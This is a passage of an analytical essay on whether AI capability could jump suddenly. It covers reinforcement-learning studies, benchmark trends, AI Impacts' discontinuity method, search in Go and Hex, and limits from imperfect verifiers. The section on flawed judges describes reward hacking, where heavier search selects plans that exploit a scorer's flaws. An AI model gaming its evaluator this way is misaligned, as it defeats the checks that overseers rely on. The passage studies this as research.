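That later increase was more than a change of style. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" or a similar word within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the model was better at using these words after errors and not after correct steps, although it also used them more readily in general. So the training probably improved a checking habit that the model already had. The "aha moment" is poor evidence that R1-Zero discovered search during the run.

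### Why one model improved and another stalled

If reinforcement learning mostly builds on existing habits, a model without them should improve less. Gandhi and colleagues tested this with two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with similarly low scores on Countdown. After the same 250 steps of training, Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30.

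Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate around step 30 of training, which the researchers call a "qualitative shift". Before training, Qwen already checked its work, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Its gains during training coincided with more checking and backtracking, while Llama did little of either throughout.

When the researchers then gave Llama examples of these behaviours before its reinforcement learning, it did as well as Qwen or better. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked just as well, so Llama was learning the behaviours rather than the solutions. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless text left its score at 30–35 per cent, which rules out the extra length as the cause of the improvement.

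This is close to the capability overhang that the argument for a sudden jump relies on. Llama could already do the arithmetic, and a few search behaviours let it use that arithmetic much better. But it learned those behaviours from examples the researchers had chosen, rather than developing them unexpectedly through gradient descent. Gandhi and colleagues produced a similar improvement by training Llama on ordinary mathematical text that they had selected and rewritten to contain more of these behaviours.

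The experiment covers one game, Countdown, and two small models. The researchers also used a language model to identify the behaviours, and Kou and colleagues found that language models used this way can report the opposite of the trends that human readers see. The comparison of Countdown scores doesn't depend on those labels, so it is stronger evidence than the findings about which behaviours increased.

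### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, went further and argued that this training adds no new reasoning ability at all. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of this is

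1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is 2 per cent, but its pass@256 is over 99 per cent. Suppose training then raises its success rate to 90 per cent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The model is now far more reliable on a single attempt, with a pass@1 of 45 per cent, but its pass@256 falls to 50 per cent because it can no longer solve the second problem.

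Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved on an easier test, and for 24 of them, at least one solution used valid reasoning.

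They also found that the base model was quite likely to write the trained model's answers itself, though they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did expand the range of problems the trained model could solve.

If this is right, R1-Zero's base model learned to search during pretraining, perhaps gradually, and reinforcement learning then turned a rare behaviour into a dependable one.

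Several later studies conflict with the strict version of this claim. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even as the model learns to solve new ones.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used up to 1,024 attempts and usually found the same decline as Yue and colleagues, especially in mathematics. But training on mathematics raised success on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024.

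Cheng and colleagues also sorted the answers to 240 questions by the strategy they used. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster method, binary search. A strategy's absence from 16 answers doesn't prove that it was new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in them.

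On long problems, it is also hard to distinguish new skills from more reliable use of old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can become able to solve problems it previously could not solve in practice by improving skills it already has, because small gains at every step multiply, as in the 50-step task described earlier.

The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. Reliability may matter more than novelty for the argument about a sudden jump, because a base model that finds the right plan once in 256 attempts is of little use to anyone who can't tell which attempt is right.

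### A long wait, then a sharp rise

The most direct evidence of abrupt learning in this kind of training comes from tasks the model can't solve at the start. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

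Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, tried each of the 100 test puzzles 128 times and failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Ordinary training did not improve the model, because none of its answers earned a reward.

Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of its test cases that it passed. A program that accepts every robot, for example, passes every test in which the robot should be accepted. The model's reward stopped rising after about 100 steps, with almost no puzzles fully solved. The researchers then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles, and then its success rate shot up to nearly 100 per cent.

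They call this grokking, but the model had also been failing on its training puzzles, so the result is more like the plateaus on parity tasks.

A simple calculation shows that a model can produce such a curve without discovering anything at the moment of the jump. Suppose it chooses between a method that works and one that doesn't, and picks the working one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a single adjustable number. Basic reinforcement learning, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, raises θ at the rate p(1 − p). The probability then changes at the rate

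p′ = p²(1 − p)².

Progress is slow when p is small, because rewards are rare and each change in θ also has little effect on p.

| Initial chance of choosing the working method | Time to reach 10 per cent | Time from 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 27 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 27 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 27 |

The model in the last row spends more than 99 per cent of the time on the plateau, although it has the working method from the start. The jump in Sun and colleagues' experiment could likewise come from a method that the model found during the warm-up or early on the plateau and then used increasingly often. Developers could detect this by counting rare successes, which would become many times more frequent before the average score rose noticeably.

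The jump also depended on preparation. When the researchers replaced partial credit with practice on other puzzles, a pattern-matching puzzle led to near-mastery, but an equally difficult number-comparison puzzle did not. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never solved any, even with partial credit. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes a different kind of failure, in which a model regularly earned rewards on some difficult examples but never improved on them, though it learned other examples smoothly after struggling at first.

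*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of when plateaus appear. If training mixes short and long problems, the model masters the short ones first. When the next longer problems are much harder, reward on them stays near zero for a long time and then rises rapidly, helped by continued learning from the shorter problems. In this account, too, abruptness depends on the gaps in difficulty between tasks. Ordinary mathematics problems vary widely in difficulty, which may be why R1-Zero improved more smoothly.

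Sun and colleagues used programs that simulate bouncing balls to test how far an abruptly learned skill carries over. They trained Qwen3-4B on six basic kinds of problem, then tested it on new ones. Its score on the training problems jumped to about 70 per cent near step 200.

| Test | Success after training |
|---|---|
| New problems at the basic level | 70–85 per cent |
| Easy, medium and hard versions | 50–75, 15–50 and under 10 per cent |
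| Combinations of two skills it had practised separately | 60–70 per cent, from near zero |
| Problems that need a different kind of solution, such as a perfectly repeating path | Near zero |

The success on combinations is impressive, but Sun and colleagues point out that combining skills may be easier in programming, where a model can join two pieces of code without inventing a new strategy. All these tests also cover only one subject. The model had learned to write a certain kind of simulator, and the experiment gives no evidence that it had become a better planner in general.

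### From mathematics and code to other fields

The figures in *DeepSeek-R1* show that DeepSeek's finished reasoning model, R1, improved on the company's ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, much more in some fields than in others. Both models were built on the same base.

| Test | V3 | R1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | +40.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 | +29.7 |
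| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | +12.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs) | 42.0 | 49.2 | +7.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 | +5.2 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0 | 63.7 | −4.3 |

The largest gains came on tasks where a model can work towards an answer and check it, and the smallest on tasks where it has to recall a fact. DeepSeek suggests that R1 improved less at software repair because its training included little of that work. R1 also learned from worked examples and from rewards for general helpfulness, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training on fields that training didn't cover.

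Cheng and colleagues ran a more controlled test, training Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not improve its performance on every task.

They explain this with a model in which reinforcement learning changes how often a network uses each strategy. Suppose a base model uses strategy A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent, and training on mathematics rewards A and B equally but not C. In the idealized limit, the trained model stops using C and keeps A and B in their old proportions, so it uses A 62.5 per cent of the time (0.5/0.8). These changes would carry over to other fields, making tasks that need A easier and tasks that need C impossible.

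*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found limited gains outside mathematics after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, though the trained model kept its other skills better than one that had learned by imitating solutions. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base improved at mathematics whichever of four fields it trained on. Its science scores rose somewhat when it trained on other fields, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly changed unless it trained on logic or puzzles.

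Logic problems and puzzles require little specialist knowledge, so a general improvement in search should help with them more than with almost anything else. This model improved so little on them, which suggests that it had learned methods for particular kinds of problem rather than one planner it could apply to all of them.

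## Do records of overall AI capability contain jumps?

If a network abruptly learned to search and improved in many fields at once, its developer might release a model far ahead of all earlier ones. AI Impacts, a research group that looked for sudden leaps in the history of technology, devised a way to measure such a lead relative to the earlier rate of progress.

### A jump measured in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures how many years early a new record arrives:

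size of jump = (gain over the last record ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last record.

Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention reaches 800, it brings 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time keeps delays from counting as jumps. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the jump is zero.

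AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. It ignores jumps of less than ten years and calls a jump large if it is at least a hundred years. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, applied this to 38 trends, including ship sizes, bridge spans and explosives. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. Nuclear weapons, for example, produced roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive.

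About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, robust jump, but it had picked trends that seemed likely to contain one, so the share among all technologies is probably much lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and roughly estimates that four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, though even four may be too many.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest, which a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to compare with AlexNet's.

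Some of the historical jumps had gradual causes. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aeroplanes became faster for years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because none could fly that far. When their range became long enough in 1919, the record jumped to about four times the speed of the fastest liners, reflecting all the earlier gains in speed at once. This resembles a capability overhang, with range as the missing capability.

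Other jumps began a period of faster progress. The highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. That rate increased to 5.7 degrees a year after a new material broke the record in 1987.

### The first reasoning models

Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that models tend to reach the top of an AI benchmark's scale within one to three years, so a single benchmark is a poor basis for a long record. Epoch's Capabilities Index therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

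In Epoch AI's index, as published in September 2026, the record rose from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3.0 points a year. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which scored 135.8 and 136.6.

The new record was 6.6 points higher than the last one, a gain that would have taken 2.2 years at the earlier pace. It came 0.2 years after the last record, so the jump was equal to about 2.0 years of progress. In December, o1 added another 6.0 points. No other record in the table, which covers models released up to August 2026, gained more than 3.2 points.

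Even these steps are far below AI Impacts' threshold of a ten-year jump, which would have required a gain of about 31 points at once. That would have taken the record from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level almost to the level GPT-5.5 Pro reached in April 2026. But the threshold is strict for a field that moves this fast. A developer that gains two years of progress in three months has little time to adapt its safety tests, even though such a gain falls well short of ten years.

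The result also depends on which earlier pace one uses:

| Earlier pace | Points per year | Jump to o1-mini | Jump to o1, counting both steps as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2.0 years | 3.7 years |
| Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models, 2023–2025 | 6.4 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| Epoch's estimate for December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.6 years | 1.0 year |

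The first pace is the least reliable because it rests on only two scores. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of that range, the pace would have been 7.3 points a year, and if it were at the top, there would have been no progress. The second pace includes models released after o1-mini, so it could not have been calculated when o1-mini came out. The third comes from an older edition of the index, which has little data on the earliest models.

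Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models also gives a range of plausible scores for the next record. In mid-September 2024, the range was 127.4 to 137.8, so o1-mini's score was high but not unusual. By mid-December, the range was 129.0 to 139.2, and o1 scored 142.7, clearly above it.

### One step, then a faster pace

Reasoning models have since improved by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this was a real change by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well they predicted the rest. On three of four measures, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

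The index's published trend lines give a rough size for the initial step. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the other line at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the slower line's pace.

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The 90 per cent interval for the date also ended before their release, which might suggest that something else caused the acceleration. But that analysis required its two lines to meet, so it couldn't represent a sudden step. If we extend the later pair of lines backwards, they cross in early February 2024. A method that requires the lines to meet would tend to date the change near that crossing, even if the real change was a step in the autumn.

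The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models have only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch points out that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change harder to detect. The three measures that did accelerate are weighted heavily towards mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check the answers.

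Epoch's researchers are also cautious about the cause. Around the same time, developers began to use more reinforcement learning and to allow more computation for each answer (test-time compute), and models began to write out their reasoning. Extra test-time compute can raise a score without any new skill in the network.

No comparable jump has occurred since. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives the model a score of 167, about 4.5 points above the previous record, set by Claude Fable 5 in June. This is the largest gain since o1, but at 14 points a year it is a jump of only about a month beyond the progress expected since June. Epoch AI's trend for earlier reasoning models predicted a score of 165.3 on the day of Astra's release, with a range of 162.0 to 170.8. From GPT-5 to Astra, the record rose by about 16 points a year.

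### The length of task a model can do

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Most of the tasks involve software.

The first reasoning models stand out much less on this measure. In Epoch AI's figures for METR's original set of tasks, the horizon grew from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling about every eight and a half months. At that pace it would have reached 23 minutes by September 2024, and o1-preview reached 22. The full o1 model reached 39 minutes in December, compared with 30 on the trend, a jump equal to about three months of progress at the earlier pace. Even that jump is uncertain, because the interval for o1 runs from 18 to 84 minutes.

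So a measure of longer practical tasks hardly shows the largest step on Epoch's index, though it does show the faster growth that followed. Epoch's 2026 report found that two separate lines are also the best fit for the data from METR's newer set of tasks.

METR's measure is now close to its limit. According to a summary by Globaia, the horizon had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, but METR considers values above 16 hours less reliable. If a new model could suddenly do tasks that take a person a month, we could tell from METR's current tasks only that it had passed the top of the scale. A smooth record up to 2026 is therefore not enough to rule out a jump among the newest models. Globaia also reports METR's estimate, from November 2026, that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment for this estimate more than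 would be ideal.

There are signs of faster progress in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that two models from that year had exceeded its earlier trend. These results could be two separate jumps or the start of a faster trend. AI Impacts usually waits for later results to decide between these, and after two jumps in a row it treats the third result as part of a new, faster trend.

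OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as "a significant jump in cyber capabilities". On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 per cent and its predecessor scored 78.5 per cent. Because 100 per cent is the maximum score, the test can't show how large the gain was. On a second test, ExploitGym, Astra succeeded 42.4 per cent of the time.

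### Leaps on a single benchmark

The sharpest recent gain was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that the best score among the leading models was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September under the same standard conditions, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

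Steady progress can produce a rapid rise on one benchmark. In the mathematics index that Epoch AI built for its 2026 report, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose every question in a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a sharpness of 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 will score 12 per cent, one with 150 will score 50, and one with 160 will score 88. If ability rises by 14 points a year, the score will go from 12 to 88 per cent in less than a year and a half, with little visible change before or after.

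This can't fully explain the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best score when the benchmark launched, has 155 points on the Capabilities Index, 12 fewer than Astra. With a sharpness of 0.2, another 12 points would have raised its ARC-AGI-3 score from 0.5 per cent to only about 5 per cent. Reaching 62.7 per cent would require a sharpness of about 0.48. Either ARC-AGI-3 separates models unusually sharply, or the newer models improved at this kind of task much more than they did overall.

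Developers may also have prepared for the benchmark, since a well-known test gives them a target. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that benchmarks are far from independent of the models they measure.

The software around a model also affects its score. OpenAI advertises a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation recorded that score with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context as it plays. The same network scored 37 percentage points lower under standard conditions. That difference is larger than the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Astra under standard conditions.

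Astra looks much less exceptional on a broader measure. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, gave it 53 points on its Intelligence Index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and six points above OpenAI's previous model. If a newly learned planner caused the jump on ARC-AGI-3, it had a much smaller effect on the other tests in that index.

### What a list of releases leaves out

A large gain by one company can appear as a small one in the industry-wide record. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 145.8 on Epoch's index in June 2025, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 153.1 in November. That 7.2-point gain was larger than o1-mini's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But OpenAI had already raised the record to 150.3, so Gemini 3 Pro raised it by only 2.8. According to Epoch AI, a new model has set the record about every seven weeks since o1, whereas GPT-4 held it for roughly a year.

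The order of events also depends on whether a model is dated to its announcement or its public launch. Epoch dates o3 to its launch in April 2025, when it raised the record by 2.4 points. But OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three days after it released o1. If the announced version was as capable as the released one, then by announcement date the record would have risen by 4.4 points in three days and then not risen again for months.

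Companies also have models that the public record doesn't include. Globaia notes that METR's figure for Anthropic's recent pace was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because METR counted newer, unreleased models.

A one-point gain may also not represent the same increase in capability everywhere on the index. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in ability as a rise from 85 to 100. The spacing depends on the assumptions behind the scale, so Epoch's choice of scale affects whether a step looks large and whether the pace looks steady.

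These records compare finished models, so they also can't show whether a network learned anything abruptly during training. DeepSeek's chat model V3 scored 133.1 on Epoch's index in December 2024, and its reasoning model R1 scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. That 6.6-point gain is as large as the one o1-mini brought, but the closely related R1-Zero improved mostly gradually during its training.

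## Would a new search ability raise performance in every field at once?

The fourth assumption in the argument for a sudden jump is that a neural network has a capability overhang and lacks only search to use it. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about chemistry, law and engineering, so a planner that could draw on all that knowledge might improve the model's work in all three fields at once.

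How much a planner would add depends on what else the work needs. Suppose a task succeeds only if five parts all work: the search, the model of the world, the judgement of outcomes, the supply of candidate plans and the execution. In one field, the search works 10 per cent of the time and each of the other parts 90 per cent, so the success rate is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 7 per cent. Raising the search to 90 per cent lifts the success rate to 59 per cent. A second field is the same except that judgement works only 30 per cent of the time and the supply of candidates 50 per cent. There, the same improvement in search lifts the success rate from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent. Both rates rise ninefold, but most tasks in the second field still fail.

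### What a planner needs besides search

The accuracy of a planner's world model limits how far ahead the planner can usefully look. If the model predicts each step correctly 90 per cent of the time, it has only a 48 per cent chance of predicting all seven steps of a seven-step plan correctly. The planner could compare thousands of such plans, but most of the predicted outcomes would still be wrong.

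Search can also choose only from the plans a network generates. If a network generates the right approach to a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it.

Gains from better thinking are limited by the time it takes to carry out a plan, which better thinking may not shorten. Suppose a scientist spends a week planning an experiment that takes three weeks to run. A system that planned it in an hour would cut the cycle from 28 days to about 21, so a laboratory could run a third more experiments. If its plans also succeeded 75 per cent of the time instead of 50, the laboratory would have twice as many successes, which is a large gain but far smaller than the increase in planning speed.

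Finally, the planner has to tell good plans from bad ones. Board games make this unusually easy, which is one reason search does so well in them.

### What search adds in Go and Hex

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, is a good place to measure the value of search because its developers could switch the search off. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who will win. A separate program then explores possible continuations. At each position it follows the move with the highest

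Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N).

Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions the program has reached through that move, P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the program has tried it. The program therefore gets its candidate moves and its evaluations of positions from the network, and the rules of Go give it a perfect model of what each move does.

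*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) rates Go programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games.

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
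| AlphaGo Zero with five seconds of search per move | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. Under the Elo formula, a lead of D points gives odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, so the full program would beat its network playing without search about 200,000 times for each loss. The gain is clearly enormous, although nobody could play enough games to check those odds.

However, AlphaGo Zero had this search from its first game, when it played at random. In a three-day training run, it explored 1,600 continuations before every move, yet after three hours it was still greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. Its strength rose smoothly as the network got better at proposing and judging moves. When Silver and colleagues kept the search fixed and compared network designs, one change added more than 600 rating points and another added about 600 more. Older Go programs such as Crazy Stone already used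 tree search but lacked good judgement.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) compared the value of search with that of more training in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks and varied how many positions each network's search could examine per move, from 1 to 512. The returns from more search followed an S-shaped curve and eventually levelled off. Ten times more computation in training could replace about fifteen times more computation during play.

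At that rate, searching 512 positions helps about as much as 200 times more training. If a developer's training budget grew tenfold every 18 months, a network that suddenly gained such a search would jump ahead by about three and a half years. This estimate is rough and comes from one simple game, but it suggests how large a jump could be where everything else a planner needs is in place.

Jones also looked for spikes in performance that might mark a sudden insight, and found none. He warns that this smoothness could be specific to Hex. His networks also had a search program throughout training, so his results couldn't show what happens when a network learns to search by itself.

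### Searching harder with a flawed judge

Researchers usually call whatever checks a language model's answers a verifier. It might be a set of unit tests for code, a vote among the answers, or a second language model. A proof checker never accepts a false proof, but most verifiers accept some wrong answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that more computation can't separate those from the right ones.

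Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for the resulting limit. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the verifier accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. If the system submits an accepted answer at random, its success rate can never exceed

τp/(τp + f(1 − p)),

however many attempts it makes. With τ at 90 per cent, the formula gives these limits:

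| Chance of a right answer per attempt | Wrong answers the verifier accepts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None | 100 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 48 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 10 per cent | 69 per cent |

The first three rows could be the same model working in three fields. It starts with the same success rate in each and searches equally hard, but it gains 99 percentage points in one field and 7 in another. A sudden improvement in search would therefore raise performance much more in some fields than in others.

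In practice, there is a large gap between producing a right answer and selecting it. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, made enough attempts at problems from the MATH test, it produced at least one right answer for 98 per cent of them, but its most common answer was right for only about 43 per cent. If one attempt at a problem fails, other attempts at it are also likely to fail. The model's average success rate per attempt was 27 per cent, which would give a 96 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. The real figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems.

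Adding judges doesn't always help, since the same plausible mistakes fool many of them. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one set of MATH problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. An answer that fools each judge 80 per cent of the time will fool a majority of three about 90 per cent of the time, so voting can make the most convincing errors harder to catch.

A flawed judge limits the benefit of search, and if the system picks the answer with the highest score, searching harder can also make its results worse. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's plans are good, and the judge usually ranks those above the bad ones. But one plan in a thousand is worthless and gets the highest score of all because it exploits a flaw in the judge.

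| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent |
| 10 | 64 per cent |
| 100 | 90 per cent |
| 1,000 | 37 per cent |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01 per cent |

The first hundred plans help a great deal. After that, each increase mainly raises the chance of finding a plan that fools the judge.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the "hacking threshold". It proves that, under fairly general conditions, stronger selection by a flawed score either changes true quality in one direction throughout or has a single best level. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in language models, but also describes a more pessimistic selection rule whose results kept improving as the number of candidates grew. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026)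 reports the problem in models that control robots, where the system increasingly chose actions with predicted scores that were too high as the number of candidates grew. With 75 candidates, choosing less strictly by score helped only modestly.

A planner that judges unfinished plans can go wrong earlier, by discarding the right one. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) had models with 7 billion parameters write solutions step by step while a verifier chose which partial solutions to continue. They compared this with writing complete solutions independently, and counted a problem as solved if any of the final solutions was right. The table shows the advantage of guided search, in percentage points, for one model and one kind of verifier.

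| MATH problems | One final solution | 32 final solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Middle level | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Hardest level, with none in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Guided search did worse with 32 solutions, even though it generated and rejected many extra steps. In 77 to 89 per cent of its failures, the verifier had discarded a partial solution that could have led to the right answer. The problem was worst on hard and unfamiliar questions, where people would most want a planner's help. These were small models with verifiers trained for the purpose, and better verifiers would presumably let guided search use more solutions before its results got worse. But a network that learned to search before it learned to judge would have the same problem in any field it didn't know well.

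### Does human history show an overhang?

Those who expect a broad jump often point to human evolution. People with brains much like ours lived around 100,000 years ago. Their descendants have since built nuclear reactors and landed on the Moon, although evolution never selected for either ability. A modest change to an ape's brain seems to have made progress possible in almost every field at once.

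Pope accepts that human abilities took off but attributes this to a peculiarity of evolution. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only genes pass reliably to the next generation, and they change slowly. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. He estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters their culture, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. In his view, human progress jumped when people could pass on enough of what they had learned, which required no sudden improvement in individual brains.

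Some evidence from biology supports the first part of this account. Waring and Wood (2021) reviewed the evidence in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* and concluded that culture appears to have more potential for adaptation than genetic inheritance.

Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to recover. Developers put most of their computation into one large model, rather than training billions of small networks and deleting each one after a single step of some slower process. They start each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse would add little.

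He still thinks AI progress could become fast, either because AI systems speed up AI research or because they seek out new training data. He expects such gains to be less abrupt and less general than the human gain, and easier for researchers to study as they happen.

One objection is that other animals also learn from each other. If culture brings so much benefit for so little effort, something must have stopped them from building on it, and a limit on individual understanding is an obvious candidate. Some readers of Pope's essay suggested that language models could face a similar limit. These models have already been trained on much of human culture, so one that crossed a threshold of understanding might suddenly learn far more from the same text. Pope's calculation doesn't rule this out, because it concerns computation and not how well a learner uses the text.

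In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope's argument covers only the first of three things that make progress possible: generating and passing on ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and continuing to build on those.

His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data and had no computer to check their proofs. They could do this because they can sense whether an idea is sound, an ability he calls discernment, which improves with practice. A chess program can also improve without limit by playing itself, but only because the rules of chess determine who won, and military strategy and running a business have no comparable rules for judging success.

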